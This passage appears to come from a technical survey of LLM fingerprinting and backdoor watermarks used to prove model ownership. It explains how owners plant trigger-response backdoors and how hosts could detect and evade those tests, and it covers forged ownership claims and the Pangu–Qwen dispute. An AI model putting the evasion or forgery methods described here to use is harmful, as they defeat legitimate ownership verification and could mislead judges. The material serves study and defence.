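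Variation in customers' queries partly protects the owner, because a host that refuses odd queries will also refuse some from customers. If a filter wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary queries, a service with a million queries a day would refuse 10,000 of them to stop perhaps 20 from the owner. Filtering is worthwhile only if the owner's queries look very different from everyone else's.

### Queries found by search

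Queries made with GCG usually look very different from ordinary user messages, because the search selects prompts that make the target answer likely and does not favour readable text. Nasery and colleagues compared 128 RoFL queries with messages that real users had sent to chatbots, and found that perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly. RoFL's prompts should survive fine-tuning better because they are so unusual, but this also makes them easier to detect.

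An owner could make the search favour readable prompts, but this would rule out many of the prompts that work best. Nasery and colleagues think odd prompts are inherent to GCG and expect that removing the oddness would make the fingerprint less effective.

*SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial counterexample. It places 64 optimised tokens in the cells of a small table, on the reasoning that unusual fragments of text are common in the tables language models are trained on, and so are less surprising there. Measured with GPT-2, most TRAP and ProFLingo queries had perplexities between about 1,100 and 22,000, while the perplexities of SRAF queries largely overlapped with those of natural questions. In the strongest version of SRAF, the source model still gave the target answer to 98% of the queries. But the experiments measured stealth only by perplexity, and a table full of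 gibberish can have an ordinary perplexity and still look strange to anyone who reads it.

### Memorised answers

The owner of a backdoor watermark can use ordinary questions as triggers, as in Scalable Fingerprinting, but the answers may still reveal the test. A model usually gives a memorised answer a far higher probability than its other answers. Chain & Hash, for instance, requires a probability of at least 90% for each secret response. The host has the weights, so it can see these probabilities even if its customers cannot. A high probability alone does not prove that the host is being tested, since any good model is almost certain of the capital of France, but near-certainty about an unexpected answer is more suspicious.

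The owner could train the secret answer less firmly, but later fine-tuning could then remove it more easily. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the answer's log-odds by 2. Its probability would fall from 99% to 93%, or from 60% to 17%. Nasery and colleagues conclude that owners cannot avoid the problem just by training less. They found that *FPEdit*, which edits a few weights directly, left the model less overconfident than fine-tuning did.

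In *KinGuard*, Xu and colleagues call this conflict a "stealth-robustness paradox" and try to resolve it by teaching the model knowledge instead of fixed answers. The owner writes more than 300 short texts about six members of two invented families and trains the model on them. To test a suspect model, the owner supplies the first half of a text and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the second half. The queries read naturally, as their low perplexity confirms. The method may still rely on memorisation, since the model is trained on the texts 300 times and scores higher when it reproduces their wording.

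The researchers also checked whether short, generic prompts could draw out a secret response without its trigger. The detection rate was 100% for Instructional Fingerprinting, 50% for Chain & Hash and zero for KinGuard. *DNF* (2026) reports the same rates for Instructional Fingerprinting and a hash-based scheme, and zero for its own watermark. In that test, the researchers counted a detection when a response they already knew appeared. A host would not normally know what to look for, so the test may overstate the risk for some schemes. It also particularly favors KinGuard, which has no fixed response to find.

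### Ten schemes against a determined host

Most of these schemes had been tested against fine-tuning and other ordinary changes, but not against a host trying to avoid detection. In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes, including post-release fingerprints and backdoor watermarks, against a host that knew each method but not the owner's secrets. A host that controlled the service could defeat verification for nearly all of them, with little harm to its users.

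The scheme that held up best was an earlier version of the watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues later trained into French text. About a third of its answers still passed when Nasery and colleagues judged each one separately. An owner who pooled the answers would probably do better, because the typical answer still had a *p*-value of about 0.05. An unmarked model would show a signal that strong one time in 20. Ten such answers, each with a *Z* of 1.64, would together give a *Z* of about 5.2, which an unmarked model would reach by chance about once in ten million attempts.

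Nasery and colleagues recommend that queries resemble those of real users and that answers not stand out in the model's probabilities. They also advise against tests that require exact repetition and marks so similar that a host could learn about one from another.

### A signal spread over many answers

The French watermark follows most of this advice because it needs neither odd queries nor fixed answers. To test whether a host would notice it, Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to distinguish test queries and answers from ordinary ones. They did not tailor its instructions to any particular scheme, and they told it to avoid false alarms. Its false alarm rate stayed below 3% on 1,000 ordinary queries and their answers.

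The judge recognised both the queries and the answers of Instructional Fingerprinting. For the French watermark and Scalable Fingerprinting, it flagged none of the queries and relatively few of the answers. Natural text evidently helps avoid detection, whether the mark is a statistical bias or a fixed answer.

The judge in this experiment examined queries and answers one at a time, so the experiment did not test whether a host could notice a pattern across many of them. Detecting the watermark takes up to 1,000 questions. A host with many French-speaking users could easily overlook these, but a host of a mainly English service might notice 1,000 French questions from one new account. The owner could spread the questions over time and across several accounts.

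The bias may also be visible outside its intended subject. Nasery and colleagues took a model with the earlier version, trained to mark medical text, and gave it prompts unrelated to medicine. Close to 35% of the texts it wrote showed a signal that an unmarked model would produce less than 1% of the time. They measured this with the owner's key, which a host would not have, so the result shows that the signal had spread but doesn't show that a host would recognise it. Still, a bias throughout a model's writing gives a host more to study than one confined to a single subject.

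Gloaguen and colleagues rely partly on keeping the subject secret, because a specialised test for watermarked models could detect theirs only with questions in French. They also tried five countermeasures against their method, some of which assumed that the host knew the subject was French. These weakened the signal, but with 1,000 questions the owner still detected it in every attempt on all three models. A host that knew the subject could refuse to answer in French, but it would lose its French-speaking customers.

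### SIF: ordinary answers about ordinary pictures

SIF applies a similar idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It is a post-release fingerprint, although it borrows its signal from text watermarking. The owner prepares each query in three steps:

1. Choose an ordinary photograph and a request such as "Describe the image", and have the model answer while software boosts a secret list containing half of the vocabulary.
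2. Adjust the photograph slightly until the model gives a similar answer, with an unusual number of words from the list, when the software no longer boosts them.
3. During this search, disturb the model's internal states in the direction that would weaken the signal most, so that the finished picture also works on moderately altered copies.

The search gives equal weight to using words from the list and staying close to the original answer. No pixel value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

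To test a suspect model, the owner counts the listed words in its answers. An unrelated model should use about 50 of them in a 100-token answer, with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 would be three standard deviations above the mean. Preparing one query takes about six minutes on an H100 GPU, or 20 hours for the 200 queries in the experiments, though the owner can prepare them in parallel.

Zhao and colleagues tested SIF against a host that filtered out odd queries and answers that seemed out of place. They measured the match rate, which is the share of queries for which the owner still recognised the model.

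| Source model | ProFLingo | Instructional Fingerprinting | PLA | SIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 7% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0% | 0% | 11% | 85% |

An ordinary query is not enough to hide a test if the answer is strange. PLA, an earlier fingerprint for vision-language models, might alter a photograph of a skier until the model describes it as "CVPR conference". Its queries had an average perplexity of 47, almost the same as SIF's, but its answers had nothing to do with the pictures. GPT-4.1, asked to judge whole exchanges, flagged 86% of PLA's and 4% of SIF's.

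Neither the filter nor the judge was specific to SIF. Zhao and colleagues argue that even a host that knew the method could not realistically remove the signal, because the owner sends few queries and varies the secret pattern between them, but they did not test this. Routine image processing is a more immediate problem. The match rate on LLaVA fell to 18% after JPEG compression and 23% after resizing, and many services compress or resize every uploaded image, or do both. At the 18% rate, 200 queries would still produce 36 matches.

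### iSeal: a secret kept outside the model

In *iSeal* (AAAI 2026), Xiong, Wu and colleagues focus on a host that alters its answers or learns from earlier tests. They call their method a fingerprint, but it is a backdoor watermark.

A registration authority chooses a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to set up an encoder, a small network that stays outside the model. The encoder turns ordinary text into an encoded string, and the owner trains the model to recover the text from the string. By default, a judge needs only one query to test a suspect model. The judge encodes a text that the authority has assigned, sends the encoded string to the service and compares the answer with the original text.

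The answer does not have to match exactly, because the model learns to reply in an error-correcting code, which adds redundant symbols that let the judge repair some damage. A code that expands a message from *n* symbols to *N* can correct up to (*N* − *n*)/2 wrong ones, rounded down. For example, it can correct five errors in a 20-symbol message expanded to 30. The mathematical guarantee in the longer version of *iSeal* (2025) holds only within that limit. Beyond it, the judge has to rely on the repaired answer being similar enough to the original text.

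Xiong and colleagues assume that the host has the weights, controls the answers and can obtain queries disclosed in earlier disputes, but does not have the encoder. They also assume a judge and a registration authority that everyone can trust, which an owner cannot provide alone. They report a 100% success rate on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters, against more than ten attacks, including changes to the answers and attempts to make the model forget a disclosed query. Two earlier backdoor watermarks had much lower success rates, in some cases zero.

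In some of these tests, someone who knew the method but not the key made queries with a guessed key. These queries never produced the mark, even when the guess was almost identical to the real key. There is a theoretical argument that disclosed queries reveal too little to reconstruct the encoder, but it treats the encoder as linear and covers only a limited number of disclosures.

The 100% result covers hosts that change the model or its answers, and does not show what would happen if a host refused unusual queries. This gap is important because iSeal's queries are encoded strings unlike anything a customer would type. Marking also lowered the scores of four models on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, by 1 to 9 percentage points, with Mistral 7B losing the most.

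### What a host gains by knowing the method

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier it is for a host to detect a test when it knows the method, in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. They studied a related problem with image classifiers, where an owner hires a company to run a model and wants to check that it has not altered the model. The owner sends pictures whose labels are especially likely to change if anyone modifies the model.

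The researchers prove that this sensitivity makes the test pictures recognisable. Let Δ be the average probability that a modification changes the label of a test picture, minus the same probability for an ordinary picture. The best possible detector then has a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on test pictures and ordinary ones) of at least (1 + Δ)/2. If modifications change the labels of 50% of test pictures and 10% of ordinary ones, Δ is 0.4 and the best detector has a balanced accuracy of at least 70%.

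For five published methods, the measured values of Δ guaranteed between 53% and 71%. Practical detectors trained on the method in use did far better, with average AUCs of at least 0.989. Detectors trained only on the other four methods caught 54% of test pictures instead of 98% for one method, and 66% instead of 96% for another. For the remaining three, they still caught at least 98%. A method can therefore look much stealthier in a test against a general-purpose filter than it would be against a host that had studied it.

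The theorem does not apply directly to ownership tests, in which the owner wants the answers to stay the same when someone modifies the model. But Hoque and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they made the test pictures harder to detect. The new pictures were less sensitive to tampering or harder to generate, and one design needed almost as many queries as ordinary pictures would.

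## What does a match prove?

An owner who finds a match may want to prove three things: that the suspect model descends from a particular model, that the owner's claim to that model is genuine, and that the host had no right to use it. Each needs its own evidence. For example, Mistral had retrained the leaked model miqu from Meta's Llama 2, so a fingerprint of Llama 2 might well have matched it. That match would have been evidence of descent, but it would not have shown that Meta owned miqu or that Mistral had broken Llama 2's licence.

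| Claim | Post-release fingerprint | Backdoor watermark | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect descends from this model | Supports it | Supports it | Test results from independent models |
| The claimant owns this model | Does not support it, because anyone with the weights can make a fingerprint | Supports it in part, because someone must have marked an ancestor of the suspect | Proof of who had the model or the secret first |
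| The use is unauthorised | Does not support it | Does not support it, though separate marks can show which copy leaked | The licence, contracts and customer records |

A match has limits even as evidence of descent. Similarity between weights is symmetric, so comparing two models' weights cannot show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. A backdoor watermark does indicate a direction, because derivatives can inherit it from the marked model but the unmarked original does not have it. A model's answers alone may also fail to distinguish copied weights from imitation. In the distillation test by Wu and colleagues, a student model scored like a derivative of Mistral 7B on the TCF fingerprint, although it contained none of Mistral's weights.

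### How often would an independent model pass?

Suppose an owner has 40 four-choice queries of the TCF type and accuses any model that gives at least 20 of the recorded target letters. If an independent model hits each target with probability *p*, and its answers don't affect one another, its chance of passing is the sum of

C(40, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁻ʲ

for every *j* from 20 to 40, where C(40, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* queries from 40. The result depends heavily on *p*.

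| Share of targets the model hits | Chance that it passes | Chance that at least one of 100 such models passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 5 billion | About 1 in 50 million |
| 25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 31% | 0.9% | 61% |
| 35% | 3.6% | 98% |
| 40% | 13% | Practically certain |

Models do not choose among the four letters at random, so *p* can be above or below 25%. A capable model unaffected by the added text will usually give the correct answer and rarely hit the target. A model that the text affects in the same way as the owner's model will hit the target more often. Wu and colleagues found that independent models hit an average of 10% of the targets for one source model, 16% for another, and 29% and 31% for the remaining two. Some individual models reached 35%. The owner therefore has to measure *p* separately for each fingerprint.

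The owner could raise the threshold, but would then miss more derivatives. To limit a model with a 40% hit rate to a one-in-1,000 chance of passing, the owner would have to require 27 hits. In the same tests, derivatives of the base version of Qwen3 hit 67% of the targets on average, and derivatives of Llama 3 hit 45%. A model with a 67% hit rate would reach 27 hits just over half the time, and one with a 45% rate less than 1% of the time.

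The owner also needs many independent models to estimate the false positive rate. Wu and colleagues used eight to eleven for each source. If none of nine independent models matches, the true rate could still be as high as 28%, with 95% confidence. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the owner would need to test about 300 models and find no false matches.

Wu and colleagues advise owners to fix the threshold in advance, using independent models that are not among the suspects. An owner who sees the suspect's score first can always choose a threshold just below it.

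### Queries that succeed or fail together

The formula above treats the 40 answers as independent evidence, which can lead to a false match. Suppose C is the target for 20 of the queries, and the added text causes a suspect model to answer C every time. It scores 20 hits and passes. If the owner had used each letter as the target ten times, the same model would have scored only 10.

Similar queries cause the same problem but are harder to notice. Suppose the 40 queries form ten groups of four, and a model that hits one target in a group always hits the other three. An independent model with a 25% hit rate now passes if it hits at least five of the ten groups, which happens 7.8% of the time. That is about 130 times the 0.06% in the table, although the average hit rate hasn't changed.

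In practice, the answers within a group would not agree perfectly, but questions on one subject, or prompts with similar added text, could still affect an unrelated model in similar ways. Wu and colleagues assume independent answers when they derive a limit on the error rate, though they reduce the risk of correlated answers by using four subjects and varying the target letters. Running the complete set on many independent models and setting the threshold from their total scores is safer, because those scores already reflect any links between the queries.

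An owner who sends the same prompt 100 times learns more precisely how often the suspect model gives the target answer, but still has only one prompt's worth of evidence about where the model came from.

### Testing many suspects

An accusation is also less reliable when the owner finds the suspect by screening many services. Suppose ten of 2,000 services run derivatives of the owner's model, and the test detects nine of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, the owner would also accuse about 20 of the 1,990 innocent services, so only about 31% of the accusations would be correct. With a rate of 0.06%, the owner would accuse about one innocent service, and nearly 90% of the accusations would be correct.

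To keep the chance of any false accusation below 1% across 2,000 tests, the owner would need a false positive rate of about five in a million per test. In the 40-query example with a 25% hit rate, this means raising the threshold from 20 hits to 24. The same correction applies to an owner who keeps testing one suspect with new query sets until one produces a match.

Other evidence can compensate for a weaker test. In the Llama3-V case, the investigators already had matching code and configuration files when they compared how Llama3-V and MiniCPM read bamboo strips. They were testing a specific suspicion, so a coincidence was much less likely to mislead them than if they had compared MiniCPM with every model on Hugging Face.

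### When the owner picks the answers at random

Some backdoor watermarks allow the owner to limit the false positive rate without testing other models. In Scalable Fingerprinting, the owner secretly picks each response at random from *k* candidates. Averaged over those random choices, an independent model cannot match a trigger more than one time in *k*, however it behaves. If the owner sends *M* triggers and makes an accusation only when more than *m* responses match, Nasery and colleagues prove that

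false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²),

provided that *m* is greater than *M*/*k*. With 100 triggers, three candidates for each and a threshold of 60 matches, the limit is less than one in a million.

The same reasoning does not work for TRAP. Its owner also picks the target number at random, but then searches for a suffix that makes the model output that number, and the suffix may contain information that leads other models to the same number. In Scalable Fingerprinting, the owner writes the trigger before choosing the response, so the trigger contains no information about which candidate the owner picked.

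Chain & Hash uses a hash to assign each of ten questions a response from a list of 256. The owner can claim a model if at least two of its responses match the assigned ones. Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of an accidental match at one in 1,000 per question, based on the probabilities that unmarked models gave to the assigned responses. The chance of at least two accidental matches is then about 4.5 in 100,000. If the chance per question were one in 256, as it would be for a random pick from the list, the chance of at least two would be about 67 in 100,000, or 15 times as high.

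*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports a later test of Chain & Hash in which three marked models gave 70%, 90% and 80% of the assigned responses, while the unmarked versions gave none. This supports the method but does not confirm the one-in-1,000 figure. With ten questions per model, the unmarked versions gave only 30 answers in total, and a true match rate of several per cent could easily produce no matches in 30 answers.

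### Why a fingerprint does not identify the owner

Anyone who downloads a published model can make a post-release fingerprint of it. A stranger could run the TCF search on Llama 3 and show that the resulting queries also work on models that others derived from it. This demonstration would be as convincing as one by Meta. A thief could also fingerprint the stolen copy, show that the original matches, and accuse the original's developer of theft.

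The owner therefore has to prove priority in some other way. For a published model, a dated release is often enough. Meta can point to the day it released Llama 3, and anyone can compare the released weights with those of a later model. The owner of an unpublished model may have checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and someone who stole only the finished weights would not have these.

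But a claimant could fabricate checkpoints. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues discuss "proof of learning", a more formal version of this idea in which the developer records intermediate models and the training data used between them, so that a judge can repeat parts of the training. The researchers note that this works only if the suspect model is identical to the developer's, and that others later found ways to produce a valid-looking record with less work than training the model.

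### Proving who had the secret first

A commitment lets an owner prove they had a file by a certain date without publishing it. The owner combines the model's weights, any secret triggers, their name and a long random string, then publishes a cryptographic hash of the result somewhere that reliably records the date. Nobody can recover the original material from the hash, and the owner cannot later substitute different material without changing the hash. In a dispute, the owner shows the original material to a judge, who recomputes the hash and checks the date.

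A dated commitment proves that the owner had the material by that date, but not that they created it. An employee who stole a model and committed to it before the company did would have the earlier date. The company should therefore commit before it gives the weights to anyone outside the team.

Liu and colleagues point out that an owner using post-release fingerprints can commit to the finished model alone and leave the queries until a dispute arises. The judge can then generate the queries from the committed model or check how the owner generated them. For a backdoor watermark, the owner must choose the triggers before release, so the commitment should cover them too.

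Few owners seem to do any of this. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamped commitment.

### What the hash proves in Chain & Hash

If the responses were unrestricted, a dishonest claimant could send ten odd questions to someone else's model, write down the replies, and present them as secret responses. Chain & Hash makes this much harder because the questions and the response list together determine the correct response to every question. If the claimant had to match all ten, any one set of questions would have a one in 256¹⁰ chance of success, or about one in 10²⁴.

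Russinovich and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that nobody can forge a claim without training the model. But their rule requires only two matches, which makes forgery far easier. A claimant could pick ten questions that the target model answers with phrases on the list, such as "Absolutely", then reorder the list. This changes every hash and assigns new responses, while the model's answers stay the same. Each new order has about a 6.7 in 10,000 chance of producing at least two matches, so the claimant would need about 1,500 attempts on average, and a laptop could compute the hashes in less than a second.

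A commitment dated before the suspect model's release would prevent a claimant from fitting the list to that model. The claimant could still fill the list with questions that nearly every model answers the same way. A judge should therefore also put the questions to unrelated models and reject the claim if their answers match too.

### When a thief adds a second backdoor

A thief can fine-tune a stolen model to respond to new triggers and then claim to be its owner. The model now contains two working backdoors, and a test of that model alone cannot show who added theirs first.

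Russinovich and colleagues settle competing claims to a model by examining its earliest public version. In their example, one party publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third fine-tunes the result. The first two parties may both claim the final model, and both may be right that it descends from theirs. The original publisher can establish priority by showing that its mark was already in the second party's model. The original release would be even clearer evidence, because it contains the publisher's mark but not the second party's.

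This rule can fail when the stolen model was private. The earliest public version of miqu, for example, was the leaked file. If the leaker had added a backdoor before uploading it, that version would have contained both marks. Mistral would have needed a dated commitment, or a trustworthy earlier copy with only its own mark.

Liu and colleagues conclude that timestamped commitments resolve this kind of dispute. A thief cannot mark or search a model before obtaining it, so an owner who committed to the model before sharing it will have the earlier date. This also works against a thief who recovers the owner's triggers or finds inputs that act like triggers without further training.

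### False claims prepared in advance

Commitments do not protect an independent developer from a claimant who prepared a false claim before the developer's model existed. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers. An honest owner chooses trigger images that unrelated models will label differently from the owner's model. A dishonest claimant instead creates and commits to adversarial examples designed to get the same wrong label from as many models as possible. A classifier that a competitor later trains independently gives those images the same wrong labels, so it appears to be a copy.

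To make the images work more widely, the researchers optimised them on several models they had trained themselves. They then tested the images on independent classifiers with different structures and training data, including Amazon's commercial Rekognition service. Each claim used 100 images. The table compares match rates with thresholds for the abstract-image watermark by Adi and colleagues and for a fingerprint made from "conferrable" adversarial examples. The strict threshold is the lowest score of any known copy, and the middle threshold is an average over known copies and independent models.

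| Independent classifier | Match rate | Watermark: middle and strict thresholds | Fingerprint: middle and strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 94.3% | 29.0% and 48.0% | 57.5% and 87.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 72.6% | 23.5% and 32.0% | 30.0% and 46.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68.4% | 42.4% and 59.0% | 28.5% and 36.0% |

False ownership claims always passed the middle threshold against all six schemes that the researchers tested. At the strict threshold, one scheme resisted every claim on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and another resisted one of the claims on CIFAR-10. Making the images for the false claims took less than 20 minutes once the helper models were ready. The attack worked even when the claimant's own classifier was much less accurate than the suspect model.

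Liu and colleagues assumed that the claimant had training data similar to the suspect's, which may be unrealistic for a model trained on rare or private data. They did not test language models, but a claimant might be able to use the same trick on them by writing a prompt that hints at the recorded answer, as some early TRAP suffixes did by accident. Most capable models would then give that answer.

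The most practical defence is for the judge to test the claimant's queries on unrelated models and reject the claim if those models also match. A claimant who can query the judge's models might design queries that pass this test, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The judge could also generate the queries. With a post-release fingerprint, the judge would need to do this only when a dispute arises, but with a backdoor watermark, the judge would have to take part before every release.

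An independent developer could instead train a classifier to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The lower match rate still passed the middle threshold for the abstract-image watermark.

A later reply, *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), extended the attack to fingerprints that compare two models' general behaviour. It used unusually easy images, which independent classifiers label correctly with high confidence, making the models look alike. With one method, the average distance between independent models and the source fell from 0.131 to 0.093 on a set of dog photographs. Genuine derivatives averaged 0.108, so the independent models now looked more closely related to the source than its derivatives did.

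*FIT-Print* adjusts the test images until the source model's behaviour encodes a chosen sequence of bits, then compares suspect models with that sequence instead of with the source model's ordinary outputs. The owner registers the model and the fingerprint with a trusted third party. In the paper's experiments, this stopped every false claim and still identified every derivative. A recorded target is not enough on its own, because Liu and colleagues had also succeeded against two schemes that required specific wrong labels. *FIT-Print* resists false claims because it requires a whole pattern that is difficult to reproduce on unrelated models.

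### Did Huawei's Pangu descend from Qwen?

A match can be difficult to interpret even when everyone can inspect the weights, as a dispute in July 2025 showed. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had said it trained Pangu from scratch. The group claimed that Huawei had instead used "upcycling", which copies an ordinary model's weights to make a larger model with many specialised parts, then trains it further.

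The group calculated the standard deviation of each attention matrix in every layer and compared how these values changed from layer to layer in Pangu and Qwen. The correlations for the four types of attention matrix were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen also showed similar patterns. As a check, the group examined several known derivatives, including an upcycled Qwen model, and found that they closely resembled their parent models.

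Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation. It said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had complied with the licences of the open-source code it used.

The paper reports high correlations but no false positive rate, and twelve models are too few to estimate one. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which the paper describes as normal for models that share training methods. If similar training can produce a correlation of 0.9, a correlation of 0.927 is less conclusive than it first appears.

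The layers of a model are also not independent evidence. If the standard deviation rises steadily from the first layer to the last in two unrelated models, the correlation between the two sets of values will be close to 1. A standard significance test that treats each layer as a separate observation would greatly exaggerate the strength of the match, just as counting 40 related queries as independent would.

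Pangu and Qwen also use different tokenizers. The group suggests that Huawei may have replaced the embeddings for tokens that did not match, but describes this as a guess. The paper also shows signs of haste. It gives Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, and it credits ProFLingo to the wrong researchers. These errors do not affect the correlations, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis.

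The best evidence for the method came later, when it identified nearly all the derivatives in LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues. But LeaFBench has only seven model families, too few to show how often the method would wrongly link two models from different companies. The correlations justify closer investigation, but they do not prove that Huawei copied Qwen. Huawei could provide much stronger evidence by letting an independent examiner inspect Pangu's early checkpoints and training records.

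The accusation of copyright infringement would need further evidence even if Pangu did descend from Qwen. Nobody disputes that Alibaba owns Qwen2.5-14B, but Alibaba released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows companies to modify it and use the result commercially. The remaining legal question would be whether Huawei had kept the notices that the licence requires. Whether Huawei had misdescribed how it trained Pangu would be a separate matter.
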